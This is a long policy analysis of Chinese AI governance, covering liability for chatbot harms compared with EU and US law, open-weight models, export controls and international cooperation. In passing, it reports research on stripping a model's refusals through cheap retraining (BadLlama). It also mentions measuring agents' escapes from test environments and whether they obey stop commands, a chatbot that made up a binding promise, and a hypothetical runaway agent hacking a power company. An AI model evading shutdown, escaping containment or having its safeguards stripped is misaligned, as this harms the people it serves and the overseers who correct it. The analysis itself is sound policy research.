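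China's case for pursuing development and control together begins with this doubt. Engineers learn to control agents by running them, finding their faults and fixing them, so a long pause could leave them with fewer agents to learn from and no better understanding of how to control them. Controlled trials, which version 3.0 encourages through regulatory "sandboxes", produce evidence that a ban doesn't. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, argues in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research report on AI safety governance", 2026) that growth will last only if companies build safety into development from the start. Safety then helps make a product people will buy, which gives companies a commercial reason to pay for it.

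China can also fairly object when Americans ask for a freeze at present levels. American companies hold much of the lead in frontier AI, and their government restricts China's access to advanced chips, so a freeze would preserve that lead. A Chinese official can believe every warning about loss of control and still refuse an agreement under which the United States stays ahead and judges who has complied. Tse, quoted in Outlook India, thinks experts in the two countries largely agree about the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them.

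The Chinese position is weaker on what to do when control falls behind, because no official text specifies how far safety may lag capability before development has to wait. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory have a more demanding version, the "AI-45° Law", which holds that progress should follow the diagonal on a graph of capability against safety. A country that followed it would have to slow development whenever capability got too far ahead of safety, even if its rivals did not slow theirs.

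Researchers can't yet plot AI safety against capability with any confidence, because they have many measures of capability and few good ones of safety. They can often measure narrower things, such as whether an agent obeys a stop command, how often it breaks out of a test environment, and whether its developer could detect the escape. A mandatory Chinese standard could make release conditional on those measurements, and American developers could accept the same conditions without first agreeing with Beijing about how fast AI should advance.

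## Assigning liability when a model causes harm

China has no AI law that settles who should pay when a model causes harm, so judges look to the Supreme People's Court's September 2026 opinions. The opinions make most claims against AI companies depend on whether the company was at fault, and they give chatbot providers some of the protection that internet platforms already have.

### Four rules for deciding who pays

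Tort law is the law of compensation for wrongful harm. Four of its rules could apply to a large model:

- Under fault liability, the claimant must prove that the defendant was careless or acted on purpose, as well as proving the harm and its cause.
- Under presumed fault, the defendant must prove that it was not careless. Zhao notes that this applies in China only where a statute provides for it. The Personal Information Protection Law does so for harm from the handling of personal data.
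- Under strict product liability, a producer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. The claimant still has to prove the defect and that it caused the harm.
- Under the notice-and-removal rule, a platform that hosts other people's posts must act once a victim sends it a proper notice. If it doesn't, it shares liability with the user for the additional harm.

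The choice between fault and strict liability matters because the claimant rarely has the evidence to prove fault. A teacher whom a chatbot falsely calls a thief can save the answer, but she can't see the training data or the company's test results. Under fault liability, she must show what the company should have done differently. Under strict liability she wouldn't have to, but the company would pay for errors that nobody yet knows how to prevent, and it might respond by making the chatbot refuse all questions about living people.

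### Producer, platform or something new

In 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, Chinese scholars began debating who should be liable when a model causes harm. If a chatbot provider is a content producer, it should be liable for a false statement much as a newspaper is, but if it is a platform, it can usually wait for a complaint before acting. Neither comparison fits well, because no person chooses the words when a chatbot makes up a crime in reply to an innocent question.

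Wang Liming of Renmin University favoured fault-based liability as the general rule in *生成式人工智能侵权的法律应对* ("Legal responses to torts by generative AI", 2023) and opposed extending product liability to what a chatbot writes. Zhou Xuefeng of Beihang University also preferred fault-based liability in *生成式人工智能侵权责任探析* ("Tort liability for generative AI", 2023). Xu Wei's *论生成式人工智能服务提供者的法律地位及其责任* ("The legal status and liability of generative AI service providers", 2023) treated the provider as a new kind of actor, with duties closer to removing content after notice than to checking everything in advance.

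One way to choose between these positions is to ask who can prevent the harm most cheaply, a test associated with the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Suppose that one chatbot answer in a million falsely accuses a named person of a crime, and that each such answer costs the victim 50,000 yuan on average. The expected harm is:

50,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.05 yuan per answer

If a human check costs 2 yuan, checking every answer costs 40 times as much as the harm it could prevent. After a complaint, however, a filter for the one false claim might cost 500 yuan. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the claim will do another 50,000 yuan of damage, the filter prevents an expected loss of 2,500 yuan, five times its cost.

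These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a notice rule is attractive. The rule's weakness is that it gives providers little reason to check even the few answers most likely to cause serious harm. Suppose software can pick out the one answer in 10,000 that accuses a named person of a crime, and one in 100 of those accusations is false. A human check still costs 2 yuan, but now it prevents an expected loss of 500 yuan (50,000 ÷ 100). A provider that skips this check saves 2 yuan and leaves other people to bear the expected loss.

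### What the Supreme People's Court chose

Article 3 of the Supreme People's Court's opinions makes fault the default. Judges may use presumed fault or strict liability only where a statute clearly provides for it. To decide whether somebody was at fault, they should consider:

- where the AI was used, how autonomously it worked, how transparent it was, and how serious and widespread the risks were
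- what the developer or provider did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible
- how far the user could foresee and control the harm.

Article 7 applies these ideas to chatbots. If generated content damages somebody's reputation, privacy or other personality rights, the victim can notify the provider. The notice must include the victim's real identity and some initial evidence. A provider that fails to take timely measures, such as stopping the model from generating the content, is liable for the harm. If a user deliberately tricked the model into producing the content, that user is liable too.

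Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, gave a practical reason for this rule. According to *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* ("The top court's red lines for AI bring certainty to innovation", Beijing News, 2026), he said that a provider can't foresee every prompt or review so many answers, but can act once somebody complains. His argument holds for checking every answer, but it is a weaker reason for ignoring obvious categories of dangerous answers.

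The court's position is closest to Xu's. The court applies a rule made for platforms without fully treating the provider as a platform. The opinions' drafters told People's Court Daily, the court's own newspaper, that they used the rule by analogy because generative AI torts closely resemble older online ones (*技术不是“免责牌”*, "Technology is no excuse", 2026). The result is slightly awkward because the 2023 measures on generative AI make the same company responsible as a *producer* of content, so it has greater duties to the cyberspace regulator than to a victim who hasn't complained yet.

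Providers that wait for complaints may still be liable, though. Members of the court's adjudication committee said that companies could not take the profits and leave the liability to others. They would not rule out applying Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which makes a platform liable without notice if it knew or should have known of an infringement. Lawyers call this the "red flag" rule. It could cover a provider that knows its chatbot regularly invents convictions. But Article 1197 was written for platforms whose users break the law, so a judge would have to extend it by analogy to cases where the user only asked a question.

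Strict liability has a much smaller role. In the copy of the opinions published by Mondaq, Article 9 applies product liability to AI products in physical form. To decide whether such a product was unreasonably dangerous, a judge should consider its purpose, ability to learn, updates and compliance with standards, and how much control the user had. The judge should also consider whether there were honest warnings about its limits and foreseeable risks. For cars with driver assistance, Article 11 lets an injured person claim against both the driver and the manufacturer if bad driving and a defect together caused the crash.

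The physical test is easy to apply but produces odd results. If a toy robot tells a child to put a fork in a socket, the parents can argue that the toy is defective. If a phone app gives the same advice, they will probably have to prove fault, even though the injury is the same and the model may be too.

Article 2 also tells judges to distinguish general from specialised models and open from closed ones, because they differ in how they work, how far their risks spread and who can control them. It doesn't specify how each distinction should affect liability. A company that sells a model only for reading X-rays can predict its uses far better than the maker of a general chatbot, so it should usually have to take more care to prevent mistakes about X-rays. The developer of a closed model can correct it for everybody at once, while the developer of an open one can't correct the copies already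 on other people's computers.

Under Article 13, a court may find open-source developers not liable if they gave away part of the code that others used to build AI software and publicly explained what that code did and its security risks. The article does not extend this full protection to someone who releases a complete AI system. The rule for partial code closely resembles the clause on code modules in version 2.0 of the CASS model law, though both could have drawn on the same discussions.

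The opinions' provisions on evidence may help claimants more than their provisions on fault. Under Article 17, if a party controls documents or data and refuses without good reason to produce them, the judge may accept what the other side claims they contain. Article 12 goes further in copyright cases, requiring a developer that denies infringement to produce its training data sources, training records and an account of how the model works. A November 2026 article on Legal 500 therefore advises companies to keep model versions, filter settings, logs and records of internal decisions.

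However, a company can't hand over logs it never kept. A judge who accepts a claimant's description of a missing test report also still has to decide what a careful company would have done before finding that the company was careless. The rule would work better if the law also required providers to keep records of complaints and corrections for a fixed period.

Victims may ask for an injunction under Article 8 before judgment if they have evidence that delay would cause harm that is hard to repair. The court can order the provider to stop the relevant service, but only as far as necessary. This could help someone depicted in a fake sexual video much more than compensation a year later.

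### What Chinese courts have awarded

Two internet courts have ruled on AI-generated images of Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero, and classified the AI company differently. The Guangzhou case, decided in February 2024, involved a website that let paying users generate pictures with a model it accessed through another company's interface. Prompts for Ultraman produced images very similar to the protected character. The court held that the website's operator had itself infringed the rights to copy and adapt the character. It also found the operator careless for having no complaints channel, giving no warning about infringement and not labelling its pictures clearly. The Chinese rights holder asked for 300,000 yuan and received 10,000 (about $1,400).

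In the Hangzhou case, users of a platform uploaded Ultraman pictures to train a LoRA, a small add-on that adapts a model to a particular character or style. Other users could then generate similar pictures. The legal commentary *AI“犯错”，谁之过？* ("When AI makes a mistake, who is to blame?", 2026) reports that the court found no automatic duty to check every upload in advance. But the platform had to take some care over infringement because it dealt directly with the public and profited from this kind of generation. The court held it liable for helping its users to infringe and awarded 30,000 yuan of the 300,000 claimed, and the appeal failed.

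In the same court's case on false output, a man named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university and got inaccurate information. The chatbot then promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. The judges held that a chatbot can't make a binding promise, and that this promise didn't count as the company's either. They rejected strict product liability and found no fault, because the company had displayed clear warnings and taken basic steps to make answers reliable. Liang's claimed loss was also purely financial, and Chinese tort law protects financial interests less readily than a person's body or reputation.

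Although he lost, providers can still be liable for false answers. People's Court Daily mentions another ruling in which a court held a provider liable because its AI had invented a criminal charge. An engineer would call both bad information about a university and a false accusation of crime "hallucinations", but they damage different legal interests.

Courts have also been stricter with tools built for a particular purpose. One writing tool produced first-person product reviews, based on invented experiences, for people to post on the social platform Xiaohongshu. *AI“犯错”，谁之过？* reports that the trial court ordered the tool's operator to pay 200,000 yuan for unfair competition, a tenth of the sum claimed. The appeal judges explained that a technology can be neutral even if a particular use of it isn't. This supports Article 2's distinction between general and specialised models, since the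 company had chosen the use that caused the harm.

In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded 250,000 yuan to a voice actress whose recordings a company had used to make a synthetic voice without her consent. Newsgd describes the case as China's first on AI-generated voices. The Ultraman awards were much smaller and may not cover a claimant's legal fees, and 10,000 yuan gives a large company little reason to improve its filters. The order to stop generating the Ultraman pictures probably matters more than the money.

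The Guangzhou court refused to order the deletion of Ultraman pictures from the training data because the website hadn't trained the model. Its ruling therefore didn't settle whether developers may train on copyrighted works without permission, and the Supreme People's Court deliberately left the question open in 2026. Ye Zhihao, Zhao Yuxian and Lu Lifeng (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, think courts are quite likely to treat unlicensed copying for training as infringement. Many scholars want the law to permit more. The draft by Zhang Linghan's group would allow training without payment under certain conditions, and MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* reports another academic proposal to clarify fair use for open-source foundation models. EU law already lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner opts out. In the United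 States, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Free use would help small Chinese developers that can't negotiate with thousands of publishers, but illustrators would bear much of the cost. Letting owners opt out is a reasonable compromise only if developers can find and obey their opt-outs. For personal information that is already public, Article 6 of the Supreme People's Court's opinions generally permits training within a reasonable scope if the person hasn't clearly refused.

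### Europe's product rules and America's lawsuits

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product subject to strict liability, even if it runs on a remote server. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules will cover products placed on the market after that date. An app developer in Europe could therefore face strict liability where a Chinese developer would be liable only if at fault.

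In Europe, claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but judges can order companies to disclose evidence. If a company refuses, the judge must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. This rule is stronger than Article 17 of the Chinese opinions, which only lets a judge accept claims about what the missing evidence contains. A European judge can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

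The directive is much less useful against false statements. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not loss of a job or reputation. Its preamble also says that information is not a product. A dosing app's miscalculation of a patient's insulin is therefore a good candidate for a claim, but a chatbot's false statement that the patient is a criminal is not.

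The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have made companies disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Member states and companies disagreed about whether it was needed, and in February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law and the General Data Protection Regulation therefore still govern claims for damaged reputations.

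American courts are working out liability for AI harms through individual lawsuits, mostly under state law, and the most prominent ones concern injury. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the maker of the Character.AI app after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case continue and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several similar cases, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

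The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Merits & Tree lists a June 2026 suit by Florida's attorney general against OpenAI and Sam Altman. Juries may be receptive to such claims. Zhao reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta negligent in designing Instagram and liable for harm to a young user. However, Instagram isn't a chatbot, and the verdict doesn't bind other courts.

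Plaintiffs have had less success with defamation suits. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found that the journalist had not believed the claim, that OpenAI had warned users about errors, and that Walters had proved neither fault nor damage. Walters also hadn't asked OpenAI for a correction before suing. The activist Robby Starbuck obtained a settlement from Meta in August 2025 after its chatbot falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, but the settlement set no precedent.

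### An invented criminal record under three systems

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells people that Lin, an accountant, has a conviction for fraud. One client reads this and leaves, which costs her 20,000 yuan. Lin then sends the provider a screenshot, proof of her identity and an official certificate showing that she has no criminal record. The provider ignores her for ten days, and on the sixth day another client sees the same claim and leaves, which costs her 30,000 yuan.

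| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main basis of the claim | The Civil Code's protection of reputation, with Article 7 of the court's opinions | The General Data Protection Regulation and national defamation law | State defamation law |
| What Lin must prove | The false answer, a proper notice, no timely response, and harm to her reputation that caused her loss | Under the data rules, unlawful handling of her data and the loss it caused; the company must then prove it was not responsible | A false statement of fact that reached somebody else, at least negligence, and usually her loss |
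| Effect of the ten days | Probably makes the provider liable | Not decisive, because the company normally has a month to answer a correction request | Strong evidence of fault in later answers |
| Who probably pays for the second client | The provider | The provider, if its handling of her data was unlawful | The provider, if the client took the answer as fact |
| Who probably pays for the first client | Lin, unless she proves earlier fault or the judge presumes it | The provider, if its handling was already unlawful | Lin, unless she proves earlier negligence |

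China gives Lin the clearest route to the 30,000 yuan, because she doesn't need to explain how the model produced the statement. Article 7 doesn't define a "timely" response in days, but ten days of silence about a documented false conviction would be hard to defend. She should save the prompts and repeat them, since judges will check whether a generated result is consistent and how far the prompt influenced it, according to Legal 500's article.

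The 20,000 yuan is harder to recover. Lin could argue that the provider already knew its model invented convictions, or rely on the Personal Information Protection Law, which requires personal data to be accurate and presumes fault if its handling causes harm. Article 3 leaves room for the second argument because that law clearly presumes fault. But a judge may prefer Article 7, which deals specifically with chatbots and reputation. Even if fault is presumed, the Hangzhou ruling suggests that warnings and basic reliability measures could be enough to disprove it.

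In Europe, the accuracy duty applies before anyone complains, so Lin has a better chance of recovering the 20,000 yuan. She may have a claim even if nobody else saw the answer, provided she can prove that it caused her real distress, whereas Chinese and American reputation claims require that someone else saw it. A European court would still have to decide what accuracy requires of a system that produces text by predicting likely words, and the company will argue that it warns users to check the answers.

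An American provider would make the same argument about warnings and cite the Walters ruling. Lin's case is stronger than Walters's because her clients believed the answer and the company ignored her evidence. The provider might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for other people's content, but that defence is hard to apply when the company's own model wrote the accusation. If Lin won, a jury could award far more than her 50,000 yuan, especially if it found that the company kept publishing the claim knowing it was false.

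Removing the sentence may be harder than paying damages for it. A filter on Lin's name would work quickly, but it could block true information about her and everyone who shares her name. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT would not output several names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had earlier accused of bribery. A filter that blocks only claims about a fraud conviction would be better for Lin, but the provider would have to test it with many differently worded questions. Article 7 requires "necessary measures", so a judge could consider whether the provider had done that testing or only blocked the exact sentence in her screenshot.

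## Handling open-weight models, exports and international rules

Lin, the accountant with the invented fraud conviction, has a remedy because the chatbot's provider controls the model and can correct it. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control, because anyone can download the trained parameters, run them on their own computers and change them. If a stranger's copy generates the false claim about Lin, the developer can't correct that copy and probably doesn't know it exists.

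Most legal duties on AI companies are based on the assumption that the company keeps control of its model. A regulator can order a company to suspend a service or retrain a model, but that has no effect on copies other people have already downloaded. A download site can delete its own copy, but thousands of others may remain in use. Authorities therefore have to act before publication or pursue whoever misuses the model afterwards. People abroad can also download the model as soon as it is published, so a release by a company in Hangzhou is in practice an export to most of the world.

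### The Chinese case for lighter duties

Official support for open source is older than the chatbot boom. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) traces it to the 14th Five-Year Plan (2021–2025). In 2024 Alibaba published the weights of over 100 models in its Qwen 2.5 family, and the start-ups Z.ai and Moonshot, maker of the Kimi models, moved from mixed strategies to more open ones. The paper argues that a technology spread across many companies and users may cope better with foreign restrictions. Openness also helps Chinese developers win the foreign customers they need. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), text chatbots earn little inside China, so a growing share of the developers' revenue comes from other countries.

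Zhu Yue of Tongji University's law school and colleagues defended China's approach in the journal *Science* in October 2025. They describe a regulatory system with six pillars, including internet courts and the gradual introduction of products such as driverless cars. Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025) reports their conclusion that the system has encouraged open-source innovation while keeping safety risks under control. The system exempts developers from filing a model with regulators if they only publish it on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, or use it only for academic research.

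The 2023 generative AI measures don't mention open source. Developers who just release model weights are exempt because the measures cover only public services, and uploading weights doesn't count as providing one. A regulator could narrow the exemption by reading "service" more broadly, so developers would be safer if a rule explicitly exempted them.

Lawyers who favour light duties usually base their argument on what a developer can know. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) points out that open developers can't predict how others will use their models, which exposes them to legal risk. A university team that had to answer for every later use would have good reason to keep its model private. The exemption also leaves Chinese chatbot users some protection, because a company that builds a public chatbot on a downloaded model becomes a provider and has to test and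 file it.

This reasoning works for ordinary content faults, which the chatbot company can filter, but not for help with hacking or biological weapons, because a criminal who runs the model privately won't file anything. A developer that can't recall a model has more reason to check it before release, when only the developer can do so.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that openness makes global cooperation possible, and that standards against reckless use of frontier AI can't be enforced without such cooperation. But governments can share test methods and incident reports without publishing model weights. The claim that China has kept the risks under control is hard to check, because nobody can count how often models are misused on private computers.

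*Open-Source AI* (2025), a report published on Shanghai Jiao Tong University's website, is more cautious. It praises open models as both a tool and a teacher for ordinary workers, but warns that these benefits won't come automatically. It treats the security risks as an open question and proposes an initiative for "responsible" open-source AI.

Hangzhou's city government published a draft ordinance in the summer of 2026 that would go further than the national rules. It is the first in China with a separate chapter on open source, according to the local newspaper 每日商报 in *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节* ("Open source gets its own chapter for the first time", 2026). The chapter covers developer communities, a possible foundation, licences and compliance certificates. The draft also proposes an exemption from liability for open-source data and a graded assessment of open-source security. Hangzhou has a strong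 economic interest in open source. ModelScope, a platform Alibaba helped found, hosts more than 170,000 open models and serves over 25 million developers, according to People's Daily's *Hangzhou emerges as a hub for open-source AI innovation*.

The graded assessment could be valuable if it covered dangerous abilities and took place before a model's release. The liability exemption is less promising. The Legislation Law reserves the basic rules of civil law for national statutes, so Hangzhou can't stop a victim from suing under the Civil Code, though it can tell its officials to be lenient.

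### Europe's exemption and the argument over misuse

The EU AI Act also favours open developers, within narrower limits. If a developer publishes a large model's parameters, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence, it doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. The developer must still respect copyright and publish a summary of the model's training content, as *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) explains. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires very large companies to ask for permission. Meta's Llama licences didn't qualify because they required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission.

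The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU threshold. The developer of an open model trained at that scale would have to test it for severe risks before putting it on the European market. Chinese law has no equivalent duty for a developer that only publishes the weights.

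Enforcing that duty against a developer with no European office is harder. Some developers try to exclude Europe from their licences, as Tencent did with its Hunyuan models. In that case, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that builds the model into a product for the European market as the provider. The AI Office can then fine that company, but the company may know very little about how the model was trained.

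Western researchers who want limits on open release worry that safeguards don't last, because anyone with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues reported doing this to a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training and found that their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining. The models could still use such information if somebody put it in the prompt.

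Defenders of open release reply that only the added risk should count, meaning what a criminal can do with an open model but not with a search engine or a closed model. On this basis, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in July 2024 that the evidence didn't justify restricting open weights, and recommended monitoring the risk. In its 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration encouraged American open models, partly in the hope that the world would adopt them. American federal policy on open weights is therefore closer to China's than to the EU's.

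Added risk is the right thing to measure, but it changes as models improve. A finding about 2024 models doesn't settle whether to release the weights of a model that can find software flaws by itself, and regulators can't reverse a release that turns out to be a mistake.

### What China proposes to control

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The catalogue bans the export of some technologies and restricts many more, as CSET (2025) notes in its translation of an earlier edition. Exporters need a licence for the restricted ones. According to The Straits Times, China had already added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American business.

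Six of the new AI entries are prohibited exports, including tools that generate malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class under Chinese data law. The other 17 are restricted exports. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists among them AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, some chip designs, translation technology for Chinese and ethnic minority languages, and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

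For large models, the restriction covers "core technologies" such as weights, source code, architecture and training methods. It applies if the model meets any one of three tests:

- Its training used at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model that met the first test and four that met the second, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and a Qwen model whose name, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, gives its size. By Alibaba's usual naming, it has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 95 billion for each token. The formula for training operations counts the parameters in use, so the tokens needed to reach the first test would be:

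10^26 ÷ (6 × 9.5 × 10^10) ≈ 1.75 × 10^14, or 175 trillion

That is about 12 times what DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. The parameter test therefore matters much more in China, where a shortage of chips has made this design popular. A developer can easily avoid the test by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters, but Alibaba has announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion and is unlikely to drop them to avoid paperwork.

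The top-ten test is the vaguest. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and ChinaTalk reports that the possible measures include overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency. A fairly weak model could qualify because it is widely used, and its developer could stop needing a licence within a month if a competitor overtook it.

A separate entry restricts models trained on "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if leaked. The Straits Times presents this as an extra condition on the largest models, but Akin treats it as a separate ground for restriction, as does the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* ("The revised technology export catalogue, part one", 2026). On that reading, a small model can need a licence even if the data never leave China. The firm describes an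 exception for models whose training data contain no more than 0.1 per cent important data, if the models also meet conditions on security and research value. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, the limit would be 20 billion.

A company's obligations also depend on how the model reaches people abroad. Most of this table comes from *商务部回应* ("The Commerce Ministry responds", 2026), in which the technology site IT之家 reproduced the ministry's answers.

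| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Through an app, website or interface | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on a phone or computer | Outside the controls, though "lightweight" has no detailed definition |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | An export, with an automatic licence possible |
| As weights delivered to a foreign customer | An export that normally needs a licence |
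| Through a first open-source release | An export, with an automatic licence possible |
| As a copy of a model already in the public domain | Outside the controls |

Companies thus have a reason to publish large models before the final rules arrive, as ChinaTalk points out.

The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately and applies until the new catalogue is in force. Exporters must register before they export any of the 40 technologies, including in deals already under way. This applies to selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad and transferring control of its owner to a foreign company. Exporters must state both parties, the destination, the intended use and the expected value, according to 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). Registration lets the ministry see who is exporting what before it decides which exports to license, but it doesn't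 count as approval.

The rule on foreign control would cover deals like Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to the purchase in December 2025, and Chinese authorities later used their investment powers to have it reversed. It is less clear whether an ordinary open release needs registration. An open licence does permit use abroad, and ChinaTalk notes that the form has a space for exports made without a contract.

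The consultation closed on 15 November. In an analysis published five days later, Akin still treated the catalogue as a proposal and said the scope of both the controls and the registration duty was unsettled.

### Security, trade secrets and foreign users

The Commerce Ministry's stated aim of keeping AI under human control fits the entry on malicious code well but the entry on very large models poorly, because popularity and efficient training don't make a model harder to control. If a Chinese company had a three-trillion-parameter model, it would normally need a licence to give the weights to one bank in Brazil, but it might automatically get a licence to give them to everyone, including criminals.

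Commercial protection explains more of the list. A commentary in HK01 describes the technologies as the country's family assets and the controls as bargaining power against American chip restrictions. ChinaTalk also attributes the entries on large models and chips to intellectual property protection. It quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security". An official who accepts that view wouldn't see commercial protection and national security as competing motives.

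But the better explanation for the open-source relief is that China also wants foreigners to use its models. Protecting trade secrets can't explain it, since publishing a model gives many of its secrets away. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* lists participation in international standard-setting among the activities eligible for automatic licences, which suggests the same interest in influence abroad. If the final rules put new open releases inside the licensing system, the ministry could later tighten the conditions without creating a new system. Developers should probably worry more about that than about the first version of the list.

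American controls mostly work at an earlier stage, by denying Chinese companies advanced chips and the machines to make them. But in June 2026 the US Commerce Department also asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. That restriction, which has since ended, went further than China's proposal, which would still let foreigners use a restricted model online.

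### What Chinese scholars want from international rules

In official texts, China bases its case for international AI rules on sovereignty and development. The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says that suppliers should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries where they offer AI, and that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use it. The principle of equal rights draws on the right to development, which the UN General Assembly declared in 1986; only the United States voted against. China uses this right to argue for technical help to poorer countries and against blocking their access to AI technology.

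The principle of sovereignty can also work against Chinese companies. Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek's app in January 2025 because of how it handled Italians' data, and China can't easily object when it demands respect for its own internet rules.

Three scholars of public policy and international relations made a more practical case in a People's Daily interview, translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University argues that AI rules have come at a bad time. Countries began to agree about climate change when relations between them were fairly good, but AI took off during a contest between great powers, so the countries with the most to agree on are rivals. He also complains of a "maze of rules" from overlapping international bodies. He wants to make the United Nations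 the main channel, with an independent scientific panel and a global dialogue in which small countries take part as equals.

Song Guoyou of Fudan University adds that some poorer countries have little enthusiasm for joint rules because AI hasn't affected them much yet. He says the Global South should build its own capacity and work through groups such as BRICS, without waiting for rich countries to treat it as an equal. He suggests military AI, health and disaster relief as areas for early cooperation.

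The capability gap is the strongest part of their argument. A country with no large computing centre and few AI researchers can't check a foreign company's safety claims, even if it attends every meeting. Training its specialists would help more than another declaration. The case for the UN is weaker where speed matters, because nearly 200 governments can agree on a scientific report but are unlikely to agree quickly on a test for dangerous models.

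Tang Shiqi of Peking University warns AI powers against exporting systems that carry a particular set of values, because cloud services and pre-trained models can create new forms of dependence. He doesn't name a country, but the warning applies to Chinese models trained to uphold the core socialist values as well as to American ones. Open weights reduce this dependence because a local university can retrain the model, but some dependence remains because few countries can afford to train a replacement.

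China's AI lawyers also present their country's system as useful to other countries. Zhang Linghan called it a "dynamic reference point for global governance" in China Daily, while Zhu Yue told Xinhua that it could serve as a ready-made blueprint. Zhang's claim is easier to defend, because another country could copy China's labeling of AI-generated content without its political rules, but the filing system depends on a regulator that can quickly take a service offline.

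### A new organisation and a line to Washington

China has also created its own forum. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and the legislature's Standing Committee ratified the founding agreement on 6 November 2026. Ratification makes the agreement a treaty commitment, unlike the 2023 initiative. Xinhua's report of the vote doesn't list the other members or describe the organisation's powers, so it doesn't show whether the organisation can set rules or will mainly run training programmes.

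The Commerce Ministry promised to make exports between the organisation's members easier when they need the technology for capacity building, sharing or joint rule-making. A government might therefore join to get Chinese models with less paperwork. This could help development more than statements about equality would, but it is not fully consistent with equal rights for all countries, because non-members would not get the same help with exports.

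The dialogue with the United States is narrower. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that American officials opened it because the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model frightened them. In September 2026 the two governments set up a consultation framework and a crisis line for advanced AI, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*. They have also discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The American name for the talks is the "super intelligence" dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026), while The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026) reports that Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

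A crisis line is useful because a runaway agent can look like a deliberate attack. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company, an early call from the American government could prevent retaliation. But the government would first have to know about the break-in, so the line depends on companies reporting incidents quickly. Open-weight models make the line less useful, because the two governments may not know who is running the copy that caused the damage.

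### Where the two agendas could meet

Western governments have put more effort into technical cooperation. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, founded an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Its specialists run joint tests and compare methods, but the network can't limit what anyone builds. China isn't a member. Its nearest counterpart to these institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese research institutions launched in 2025.

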